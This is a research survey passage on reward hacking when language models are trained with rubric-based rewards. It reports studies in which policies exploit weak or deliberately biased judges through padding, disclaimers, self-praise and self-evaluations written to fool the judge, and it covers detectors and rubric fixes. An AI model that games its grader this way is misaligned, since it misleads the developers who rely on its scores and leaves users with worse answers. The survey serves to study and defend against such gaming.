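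A policy can still learn well when many of its rewards are randomly wrong. In one experiment from the survey, flipping the rewards on 40% of the questions only lowered a Qwen model's final score on a set of maths problems from 75.9% to 72.0%. But a Llama model collapsed when 30% were flipped, even though $J$ was still 0.4, so the formula is only a rough guide. The two kinds of error also aren't equally harmful. In a programming experiment with $J$ at 0.3, the policy reached 16.0% when most errors were wrongful rejections and 14.6% when most were wrongful acceptances, compared with 20.8% without errors.

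Errors that follow a pattern can do far more damage, because the policy can learn the pattern. On a set of arithmetic tasks, accuracy reached 85.6% with a sound checker but fell to 0.6% with one that accepted any answer containing a particular trigger word. When the trigger was a polite opening, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The damage depended on how often the policy used the trigger before training and how much extra reward it earned. A trigger that worked only half the time earned too little for the policy to learn to use it.

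### A weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues tested how errors from an ordinary judge marking ordinary rubrics affect training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and another used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, with all other settings the same.

A panel of three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same responses against the same rubrics. The panel's marks never entered the reward. Before training, the two judges compared with the panel's majority vote as follows, as shares of all marks:

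| Judge and subject | Agrees with the panel | Credits a criterion the panel rejects | Rejects a criterion the panel credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

The panel's marks suggest that the untrained policy meets about a quarter of the medical criteria. If so, GPT-4o-mini accepts roughly 14% of unmet criteria and rejects 27% of met ones, which gives a $J$ of about 0.6. If its errors were random, they should only have slowed training.

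When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, the reward it gave kept rising after the panel's had stopped. In medicine, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. When GPT-OSS-120B was the training judge, the two rewards rose together.

To see how much of the rising reward was undeserved, Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints 25 steps apart. They took the criteria that the training judge credited at the later checkpoint but not at the earlier one, and computed

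$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of the new credits that all three panel judges reject}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}.$$

Suppose the judge newly credits three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects the last two. The exploitation rate is then (3 + 2)/10, or 50%.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. When GPT-4o-mini judged medical answers from more capable policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

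HealthBench gives a more independent check, because it has its own prompts and rubrics. GPT-4.1 marked the medical policies' answers to 1,000 of its prompts:

| Training step | GPT-4o-mini as training judge | GPT-OSS-120B as training judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

With the weak judge, the score peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain. The paper reports a 25% loss, but its figures give 19%. The policy still ended well above where it started, so someone who used the weak judge and stopped training at the right time would have got most of the benefit.

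The exploitation rate is harder to interpret than these scores, because not every new credit reflects something the policy has learned. The policy writes a fresh response at each checkpoint, and the judge's marks vary too, so some criteria would switch from rejected to credited even if training had stopped. As real improvement slows, these chance switches make up a larger share of new credits, so the rate can rise even if the policy isn't getting better at fooling the judge. The growing difference between the two rewards and the decline on HealthBench are stronger evidence that something went wrong.

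The panel also makes mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with human experts on about 3,200 criteria in each subject, using macro-F1, a score that gives passes and fails equal weight. The panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored about 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. GPT-OSS-120B therefore agreed with the experts about as well as the panel's members did, so some of the "exploitation" recorded against it may be the panel's error.

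Requiring all three panel judges to reject a credit makes the measure more cautious, but it can't remove mistakes that the judges share, which are common. According to *Checking the Checkers*, nine leading judges together carried only about as much information as two independent ones. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained each setting only once, so small differences between runs could be due to chance. The contrast between the weak and strong judges is the most reliable result because it is large and appears in both subjects.

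### Three kinds of undeserved credit

Across the four main runs, the panel unanimously rejected 53,447 new credits. A language model compared the judges' explanations for each case, and Mahmoud and colleagues sorted the results into three types. The examples here are invented.

| Type | Share | Criterion | What the response says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only part of the criterion is met | 36.0% | Explains that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding and can irritate the stomach | Ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding |
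| The judge fills in what the response only implies | 34.6% | Advises asking a pharmacist before taking ibuprofen | Some painkillers don't mix well with other medicines |
| The match is too loose | 29.4% | States that ibuprofen stops platelets from clumping | Ibuprofen affects the blood |

GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of types was nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. It seems the policy didn't need to discover a strange trick, because a judge that accepts partial or vague statements lets the policy earn marks easily by making them.

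The judges' most common error, at 32.9% of all cases, was overlooking one half of a two-part criterion. Their instructions already told them to reject a criterion if any part was missing, so a stricter instruction may not help much. Splitting the criterion in two would give the judge less to overlook. For the other two types, a rubric writer can name the exact claim that must appear and add an example of a near miss that should fail.

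The sorting method assumes that the panel was right every time, because the model was told to explain why the training judge "was fooled". In some of these cases, it may have been reasonable to give credit, and the panel may have been too strict.

### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Running three leading models on every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose the self-internalization gap, which needs the rubric and the policy but no outside judge. It measures how closely the policy's normal behaviour resembles its behaviour when it can see the rubric.

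The policy first receives each prompt together with its rubric $C$ and writes ten responses. A program then reads off how probable the policy finds each response with the rubric in view and without it. If $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token, the gap is

$$\Delta = \operatorname{mean}\bigl[\ell(y \mid x) - \ell(y \mid x, C)\bigr],$$

averaged over the responses $y$ to 300 prompts $x$. It is normally negative, because the policy wrote the responses with the rubric in view. Suppose the average is −1.2 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, which gives a gap of −0.3. If training raises the first figure to −1.0, the gap shrinks to −0.1, so the policy now writes more as it would if it knew the criteria.

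This works only if the responses written with the rubric are good, and the panel's marks suggest that they were. Even before training, the policy scored 0.75 in medicine when it saw the criteria, about twice the best score it ever reached without them. These responses stayed good throughout training, so a decline in their quality doesn't explain why the gap closed.

Within each of the four runs, the gap and the panel's reward correlated at 0.91 to 0.97, but both rise for much of the run, so the timing of their peaks is more informative. Under the weak judge, the gap peaked (came closest to zero) midway through training, within 100 steps of the panel's peak, while the training judge's reward peaked at or near the end. In medical runs with three sizes of policy, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13 points out of 100 on the panel's reward, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping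 at the peak of the training judge's reward.

Longer responses don't seem to explain the result. Responses grew most under the weak judge, to 4.1 times their original length in medicine, but the gap stopped closing in those runs. The signal still depends on the rubric, so it can't reveal faults that the rubric doesn't cover. In the same study, judges without the rubric often preferred the untrained policy, even over one trained with the strong judge.

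### Planting a known bias

With an ordinary judge, nobody knows in advance which mistakes the policy will learn to exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted the mistakes themselves. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses the reward

$$R = R_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b,$$

where $R_{\text{clean}}$ is a judge's ordinary rubric score. A second judge sets $b$ to 1 if the response has a chosen feature and to 0 otherwise, and the bonus $\alpha$ was 0.5 in the main runs. Only the total reaches the policy, but the researchers can follow both parts.

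Wang and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on instruction following and on medical questions. In each run they gave the grader a preference for certain words, a reassuring tone, praise of the response itself, or a fixed layout. The model exploited the preference in six of the eight combinations of task and preference. The exceptions were tone in instruction following and layout in medicine, which they think were too rare in those settings for the model to discover in time.

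They dated the start of hacking to the first step at which two measures both passed their thresholds: the average difference between the total and clean rewards, and the share of top-scoring responses with the planted feature. They tried twelve pairs of thresholds and took the most common result.

| Task | Planted preference | Onset (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Tone | 68 | 1.02 |
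| Medicine | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Layout | 301 | 0.86 |
| Medicine | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and poor responses during the first 60 steps. If 20% of good responses and a third of poor ones have it, the odds are 0.25 and 0.5, so the ratio is 0.5. In the three cases where the bias was discovered early, the ratio is close to 1, so the feature had almost no association with quality. Self-praise, which was discovered late, was more common in poor responses, so the clean reward would have discouraged it at first. These results support a narrower claim than Wang and colleagues' conclusion that policies discover a bias sooner when its feature goes along with good work. With only six runs, differences in how common each feature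 was at the start could also explain much of the pattern.

Once hacking began, it usually spread fast. The share of responses with the feature rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps in every case except layout. Layout was also the feature the policy produced least reliably on request, succeeding in 66% of attempts, compared with 95% or more for the other features. Changing the size of the bonus hardly affected how fast the layout spread. That may be partly because group standardisation cancels the size of the bonus when the clean scores in a group are equal.

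The hacked policies were worse at their own tasks than policies trained on the clean score, though not always worse than the untrained model. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8, and training on the clean score raised this to 47.4. Training with a planted preference for certain words gave 44.4, compared with 43.2 for a preference about tone and 36.1 for a preference for self-praise.

A bonus of 0.5 for a single feature is an unusually strong and tidy bias, and the clean judge presumably has weaker biases of its own. CHERRL can therefore show how a policy finds and spreads a shortcut, but not how often this happens with ordinary judges.

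### Finding the onset in training logs

Because the onset is known in CHERRL, Wang and colleagues could test whether an automatic detector finds it. Their detector is a language model with tools for reading responses, computing statistics and tracking hypotheses. It has access to the prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores from each step, but not to the clean scores or the planted preference. It usually compares early and late responses, guesses what has changed, and then searches the steps in between for the onset of the change.

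Five of its six estimates were within 16 steps of the reference onset. The sixth, for the layout shortcut, was 82 steps late. But that shortcut spread so gradually that the twelve threshold pairs gave onsets from step 301 to step 443, and the estimate fell within that range. The errors totaled 120 steps, compared with 198 for a general coding agent that used the same model. Simpler monitors that read the policy's reasoning at fixed intervals missed three of the six cases. Searching one run's logs cost about five cents.

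These results are promising, but every run in the test contained hacking, so they don't show how often the detector would raise a false alarm on a healthy run. The detector also searched the logs after training had finished, when it had the whole run to work from. It sometimes found the right time but the wrong cause. In one case, it identified padding when the responses had shifted to a reassuring tone. A developer would still need to read the responses before changing the reward.

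### Errors that do no harm, and some that help

The studies so far treat a wrong mark as a defect. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, argue that some wrong marks make no difference and that others speed up training. They classify errors by their effect on how fast the true reward rises:

| Error | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| A bad answer gets a higher score than the best one | Harmful: the policy may learn the bad answer |
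| A bad answer gets a middling score and is more common than the best one | Harmful: the policy may get stuck on it |
| An answer gets a wrong score that is below the policy's average | Usually harmless, unless it is the best answer |
| A very unlikely answer gets a wrong score | Usually harmless |
| A mediocre answer gets a low score and is more common than the best one | Can help: the policy doesn't get stuck on it |

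The argument starts from how a policy's probabilities change. A language model gives each possible answer a number, its logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. In the simplest version of the theory, where answers have nothing in common, the logit of answer $y$ grows at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y) - V\bigr),$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the answer's probability, $r(y)$ its score and $V$ the policy's average score. An answer with a score below $V$ loses ground whether its score is slightly or badly wrong. A very unlikely answer barely moves because $\pi(y)$ is close to zero. These are the two harmless cases.

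The helpful case comes from the same formula. Suppose the best answer scores 1 and has a probability of 1%, while a mediocre answer scores 0.8 and has a probability of 20%. Many bad answers, each scoring −1, share the remaining 79%. The average score is then −0.62.

| Score of the mediocre answer | Growth of its logit | Growth of the best answer's logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (correct) | 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.284 | 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 |
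| −1 (too low) | 0.20 × (−0.02) = −0.004 | 0.01 × 1.98 = 0.020 |

With correct scores, the mediocre answer's probability rises so fast that the best answer's probability falls at first. Once the policy writes the mediocre answer almost every time, the average score is close to 0.8, and the rare best answer has little effect. If the grader wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the policy moves towards the best answer from the start. Shang and colleagues prove that correct scores can delay training by any amount of time if the best answer starts out unlikely enough.

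The same argument explains why a bad answer with a middling score is harmful even when the best answer still scores higher, and it also applies to partial credit. Shang and colleagues trained a small model on prompts with two requirements, giving either half the reward for meeting each or the full reward only for meeting both. When one requirement was much easier than the other, partial credit could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while the all-or-nothing reward taught both. When the two were about equally hard, both rewards worked. But in some other pairs with one easy requirement, partial credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

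The proofs assume a single prompt, a simplified policy and exact knowledge of the average update. If the mediocre answer resembles the best one, learning it may help the policy reach the best answer, and marking it down would lose that benefit. The guarantee about unlikely answers also weakens with longer training, because an answer must be rarer at the start for its wrong score not to matter. An error can therefore be harmless for hundreds of steps and then begin to matter, which may be what happened with self-praise in CHERRL.

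In these terms, the mistakes that Mahmoud and colleagues found are the harmful kind. Partial and vague statements are common, and the weak judge scored them as if they were complete. Wrongly rejecting them would have been the opposite error, which could even have helped, provided some responses in the group were good enough to earn the credit.

### Agreement is a limited guide to choosing a judge

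Developers usually choose a judge by how often it agrees with people or with a stronger model, which treats all errors alike. Shang and colleagues tested a measure that does not count a ranking error if every worse response still scores below the policy's average. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and checked which measure best predicted how much the language models improved. The new measure usually did better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

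Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, found that a rubric judge's accuracy was also only loosely related to how well the trained model performed. They trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial tasks with up to twelve judges, then had three leading models mark the results. In medicine, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.46 when trained with Grok 4.20 as the judge and 0.37 with GPT-OSS-20B, although GPT-OSS-20B agreed more closely with the leading models. Training with the much cheaper Gemma 4 26B gave 0.45. Gemma cost about $0.45 per 1,000 tasks, compared with $133 for Claude Opus 4.6.

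Policies trained with Gemma 4 26B as the judge came, on average, within one point out of 100 of the best result. But Plesner and colleagues chose that judge after seeing how the policies turned out, so someone choosing in advance should expect to do worse. Simply taking the cheapest judge with at least 80% accuracy lost 2.7 points on average and 6.2 in one medical comparison. Very weak judges could do harm, and one left the smallest policy well below its score before training.

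These findings fit those of Mahmoud and colleagues, who compared a clearly weak judge with a strong one. Agreement can rule out the worst candidates without ranking the rest. One reason is that overscoring every response by the same amount lowers a judge's agreement but leaves the advantages unchanged, while overscoring only long responses changes what the policy learns. *Judging the Judges* (2026) also reports that the choice of judge affects the trained policy when the rubric stays the same, and combines several judges to produce the reward. Combining judges should help most when they make different mistakes.

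In the tests by Plesner and colleagues on hard medical prompts, two judges, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3-8B, had almost the same agreement score, about 0.76. Training with Gemma produced one of the best 8-billion-parameter policies, but training with Qwen, the same model as the policy, left the policy below its starting score. Agreement measured on a fixed set of responses can't show which errors the policy will learn to exploit, and it may fall as the policy changes. *Checking the Checkers* cites a judge that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. Developers therefore need to keep checking the judge on the policy's newest responses, especially those whose scores have risen most.

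## When the score omits part of what is wanted

A judge can mark every criterion correctly and still give the worse of two answers the higher score, because the criteria may leave out something that matters to the user. The warfarin rubric has four criteria, and none covers length or invented facts. A response can earn full marks even if it includes three pages about other painkillers with several false claims.

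Skalse and colleagues showed in 2022 that almost any imperfect proxy can be hacked in principle. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied training with learned reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. According to *Rubric Dropout*, they found that the true reward rises, peaks and then falls as training continues. Later work found the same curve with rubrics. In a medical experiment from *Rubric Dropout*, GPT-4o-mini judged an 8-billion-parameter model during training, and both GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the model's answers on a separate benchmark. The score from Claude Sonnet 4.6 peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising, to 72%.

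A curve like this doesn't show whether the judge or the rubric is at fault. To separate the two, Mahmoud and colleagues had the same judges compare answers with and without the rubric.

### The same judges with and without the rubric

They used the medical model they had trained with the stronger judge, whose marks had stayed close to those of the three-model panel. The panel compared this model's answers with the original model's on 500 prompts. In the version without a rubric, the panel's judges scored each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and then gave it an overall mark.

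The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. (The paper's table, which leaves out ties, gives 86.3% and 82.2%.) On 304 of the 432 prompts without a tie, the panel chose the trained model's answer when it had the rubric and the original model's when it didn't.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
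|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The choice of training judge still mattered. In medicine, the overall mark fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, the declines were 1.65 and 0.31. Using the strong judge avoided more than half of the decline in medicine and about four fifths in science. But even the science model trained with the strong judge won only 37.6% of its comparisons with the original model.

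### Why rubrics list facts more easily than faults

Mahmoud and colleagues suspected that the rubrics rewarded adding content much more than they penalised mistakes. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria into presence criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and absence criteria, which reward it for avoiding a fault. Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%; the rest was unclassified.

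A pharmacist can list the few facts that a good answer about warfarin and ibuprofen should contain, but not every false or irrelevant statement that a model might add. A model that adds a claim under such a rubric therefore gains marks if the claim matches a criterion and usually loses none if it is wrong.

| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
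|---|---|---|---|
| A specific factual claim | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and formatting | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Something to leave out | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Freedom from errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

The largest gain was on disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any medical answer. Specific facts improved much less, although they carry about half the weight. As *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) notes, a weighted sum lets easy criteria such as disclaimers make up for missing a critical one. To prevent this, developers can group criteria so that a response earns credit only if it meets the whole group. But if the group contains only presence criteria, false claims still don't lower the score.

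The evidence linking the rubric's balance to the worse answers is correlational. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training. Mahmoud and colleagues compared responses to the same prompt at eight points in training, since pooling different prompts would mislead: hard prompts have both fewer satisfied criteria and more errors. Responses that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20). Absence criteria had no such link with length. Length, errors and presence marks all rose during the same run, so these correlations don't establish a cause.

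The share of claims that were wrong had almost no correlation with presence criteria (−0.01), so the extra errors seem to come mostly from making more claims, each about as reliable as before. Training the same model again with more weight on faults would be a controlled test, and Mahmoud and colleagues name this as a next step.

On HealthBench, where absence criteria carry 22.5% of the weight, the trained model's overall mark without a rubric fell by only 0.24 points. The model never trained on HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, so they can't account for the small drop. Its answers to these prompts also grew less, by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.8.

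### Are judges without a rubric a better standard?

The judges without a rubric still had detailed instructions, which favoured short answers. The instructions ranked a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. They also based the mark for factual correctness on the number of errors, with a 5 for one or two and a 3 for three or four. If 5% of a model's claims are wrong, an answer with 20 claims contains one error and gets a 5, while an answer with 60 claims contains three and gets a 3. Counting errors is reasonable, because readers of the longer answer encounter more false statements. But the lower mark doesn't mean that the model has become less reliable per claim.

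Other judges without a rubric prefer long answers. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) trained a model from the same family on human-written rubrics. On AlpacaEval, where a judge compares answers to everyday requests, the model's win rate rose from 30.0% to 46.4%. After a statistical correction for length, it went from 28.2% to 28.0%. The result depends heavily on how the judge treats length, so removing the rubric doesn't give a neutral measure of quality.

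A judge without a rubric can also overlook an important omission. For a patient who needs urgent care, a missing warning may matter more than unnecessary length. On HealthBench, the medical model improved under the physician-written criteria, but judges without a rubric slightly preferred the original model.

Mahmoud and colleagues compared the panel with human experts only on individual criteria, so we don't know which overall verdict doctors or patients would share. The answers nearly tripled in length, so it is hard to dispute that they became less concise. Whether they also became less factually correct is less certain because of how the judges counted errors. Judging without the rubric is a useful check, but training on those judgements would replace one incomplete target with another. Blind comparisons by doctors would be better evidence.

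### Scoring on a random part of the rubric

*Rubric Dropout* proposes removing a random share $f$ of a prompt's criteria at each training step and computing the reward from the rest, which requires no new criteria. The method keeps at least three criteria and uses the same ones for every response in a group, so the scores remain comparable. A heading that satisfies "well organised" then earns marks only when that criterion is included.

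Let $w_k$ be the weight of criterion $k$, and let $\delta_{k,i}$ be response $i$'s mark on it minus the group's average mark. If the program drops each criterion independently, the response's centred score $u_i$, before any division, has

$$\mathbb{E}[u_i] = (1-f)\sum_k w_k\,\delta_{k,i}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}[u_i] = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_{k,i}^2.$$

Suppose one response is ahead by 1 on a single criterion of weight 5, and another is ahead by 1 on five criteria of weight 1. If half the criteria are dropped at random, both have an expected lead of 2.5, but the standard deviation is 2.5 for the response that relies on one criterion and 1.1 for the other. The first response therefore gets a much noisier signal. On average, training still pushes the policy towards the same rubric, with the same omissions. *Rubric Dropout* presents this argument as an intuition, not an established explanation.

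The table shows the stronger judge's average score, in percent, late in training (steps 400 to 600). The columns give the share of criteria dropped.

| Model size | Medicine, none | Medicine, 30% | Medicine, 50% | Science, none | Science, 30% | Science, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
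| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The gains in science are fairly convincing, but those in medicine may be due to chance. Only the 4-billion-parameter medical model with half the criteria dropped had a repeat run, which scored 23.1, about the same as training without dropout. The largest medical model scored 27.7 with 60% of the criteria dropped, below its score without dropout. Giving extra weight to the criteria on which responses differed most produced a still lower score of 27.0.

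Dropout mainly slows the decline. The largest science model fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 without dropout, and still fell 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. The peak changed little, from 67.5 to 69.8. A developer who can occasionally check scores with a strong judge would therefore gain more by stopping near the peak than by using dropout. Stopping at the peak without dropout would have given a score of 67.5, compared with a late average of 57.4 with dropout.

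Some rubrics state the same requirement several times. If three criteria are near copies and the program drops each with a probability of one half, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit, so the requirement disappears half the time. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout across the six combinations of subject and model size. The largest gain, however, comes from a comparison with the weak repeat run; comparing the first run of each method would have put Block Dropout 1.1 points behind.

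Both versions can weaken a shortcut that exploits one criterion or one tendency of the training judge, but neither can add a criterion that nobody wrote. The stronger judge also scored answers against rubrics, so the tests could miss the kind of decline that appeared when Mahmoud and colleagues removed the rubric.

### Attacking the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to search for bad answers that earn full marks, so that gaps in a rubric can be filled in advance. In one example, the rubric for a question about France's capital checks only that the answer is Paris, so a response that places Paris in Asia gets a perfect score.

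Their method, RubricArmor, repeats two steps for up to seven rounds:

- **Attack.** One model writes a response with a deliberate defect. The attack succeeds if the response meets every criterion and a separate judge confirms that the defect seriously lowers its quality.
- **Repair.** Another model revises the rubric. The program accepts the revision if the bad response now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model finds that the valid criteria are still intact.

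Yang and colleagues first tested whether the repaired rubrics gave the better of two responses a higher score. On nine sets of such pairs, average accuracy rose from 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote directly to 77.1% after repair. The best competing method reached 74.0%. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects without writing a response, and 72.8% when it wrote responses without deliberate defects. Actual bad responses therefore seem to reveal gaps that a model doesn't find by criticising its own rubric. The rubrics hardly grew, from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on one benchmark, so most of the improvement came from better criteria.

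They then trained three models on about 2,000 user requests. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 combinations of model and measure. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval was 28.9% before training, 30.2% after training with the unrepaired rubrics and 33.6% with the repaired ones. For a newer 4-billion-parameter model, RubricArmor and the next best method were nearly tied on the same measure, at 42.4% and 42.2%.

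The length correction makes these results more relevant to padding than a plain win rate would be, but Yang and colleagues still call them only indirect evidence against reward hacking. The attack also looks only for bad responses that earn full marks, and a policy can become worse overall while its score rises from low to middling. Mahmoud and colleagues found this problem in a medical model that ended up meeting only about 43% of its rubric by weight. RubricArmor's criteria stay fixed once training starts, so they cover only the faults that the attack found beforehand.

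### Revising the rubric during training

Another approach is to watch what the policy writes and add criteria as problems appear. Rezaei and colleagues pair a response from the current policy with one from either the original model or the policy at the previous step. A language model looks for differences between the two that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. Eight pairs per prompt yield about eight new criteria, which the researchers add to the human-written ones before computing the rewards.

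Suppose the question is how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric asks only that the response say limewater turns milky. A response can say this and then add an irrelevant detail about acids without losing marks. If the other response in the pair is shorter, comparing the two can reveal the padding. The new criteria all have positive weights, so the model has to phrase a fault as something to avoid, as in "The response avoids over-specification and over-enumeration."

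A short proof supports the idea. Let $g_U$ be the average update under a complete set of criteria, $g_R$ the update under the listed ones, and $w_I$ the weights of the missing ones. Then

$$\lVert g_U - g_R \rVert_2 \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \rVert^2}\;\lVert w_I \rVert_1.$$

The last factor is the total size of the missing weights, so finding a missing criterion lowers this limit on the error. The proof assumes that the criterion belongs in the complete set. A criterion that the user doesn't care about would introduce a new error.

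The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter model. The first three columns of numbers are win rates, in percent, and the last is accuracy on GPQA-Diamond after separate training on science prompts.

| Training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-corrected | Arena-Hard | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 34.7 |
| Judge's rating without a rubric | 42.2 | 26.9 | 51.0 | 34.5 |
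| Human-written rubric | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| The same, plus fixed general criteria | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 | 36.6 |
| The same, plus criteria from single responses | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 33.6 |
| The same, plus criteria from pairs (original model) | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 | 37.6 |
| The same, plus criteria from pairs (previous step) | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

Criteria from pairs did better than criteria from single responses on all four measures, which supports using comparisons. Correcting for length shrinks the gain over the human-written rubric from 8.6 points to 2.4 for the last row. Fixed general criteria did almost as well on that corrected measure, at 30.3%, and they take much less work because a developer writes them once for all prompts. The advantage of revising the rubric is clearer on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests.

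In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) use changing rubrics to train a model that searches the web and writes long reports with citations. For each question, a language model writes initial criteria from search results, and these stay in use throughout training. At every training step, the language model also reads several reports by the model being trained, then adds positive criteria that reward useful findings the rubric doesn't yet cover and negative criteria that penalise bad habits, such as copying retrieved passages word for word to make the citations look precise.

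Reinforcement learning raised the model's average score on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. In a separate comparison, removing the changing criteria lowered the average by up to 2 points, and the gap widened as training continued. Most of the improvement therefore probably didn't depend on revising the rubric. The choice of starting rubric also made a difference of about 2 points. In shorter runs with fixed rubrics, the average was 54.8 with one general rubric for all questions, 55.6 with criteria that a model wrote from memory and 56.7 with criteria based on web searches.

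The method also doesn't need a stronger model to write or apply the criteria. After 1,000 steps, the average was 58.3 when the policy's own starting model did both and 59.6 when GPT models did.

To limit the number of added criteria, Shao and colleagues keep those on which the responses' scores vary most. But scores also vary when a judge marks inconsistently, so the program may keep a vague criterion over a clear one. In *Rubric Dropout*, giving extra weight to criteria with highly varied scores worked poorly, which is a reason for caution, although that experiment reweighted a fixed rubric. The program may also remove a penalty when it is most needed. If every response starts to copy its sources, the criterion against copying no longer separates them, and the program drops it. The language model would then have to detect the copying again.

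Comparing two responses has a similar limitation, because it doesn't reveal faults they share. A policy trained this way can therefore keep a fault it had from the start. Revising a rubric can also change what it requires. *MetaRubric* addresses this by revising criteria in response to the policy's errors while preserving the requirements the initial rubric was meant to express.

A changing rubric also makes the training reward harder to interpret, because a score of 0.6 may be based on different criteria a hundred steps later. Shao and colleagues found that a higher training reward did not necessarily mean better benchmark results. Developers who revise their rubrics still need a fixed test that is not used in training.

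### Adding penalties for faults

The obvious remedy for rubrics with too few penalties is to add more. He and colleagues, whose all-or-nothing reward did best on complex instructions, found that their model wrote long self-evaluations that fooled the judge. *Rubric Dropout* describes their response, a fixed set of negative criteria for known failures, and points out that someone has to write these criteria. The comparison in *DR Tulu* doesn't isolate the effect of penalties, because removing the changing criteria removed positive ones as well as negative ones. The test of fixed general criteria in the table above comes closer to isolating it, and those criteria improved the length-corrected win rate by 2.3 points.

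The size of a penalty matters as much as its presence. Suppose an extra paragraph has a 30% chance of meeting a criterion worth 2 points and a 20% chance of containing an error, which the judge would catch half the time. The paragraph adds 0.6 points on average before any penalty, so leaving it out scores higher only if the penalty for an error is more than 6 points. The most important fact in the warfarin rubric is worth only 5 points.

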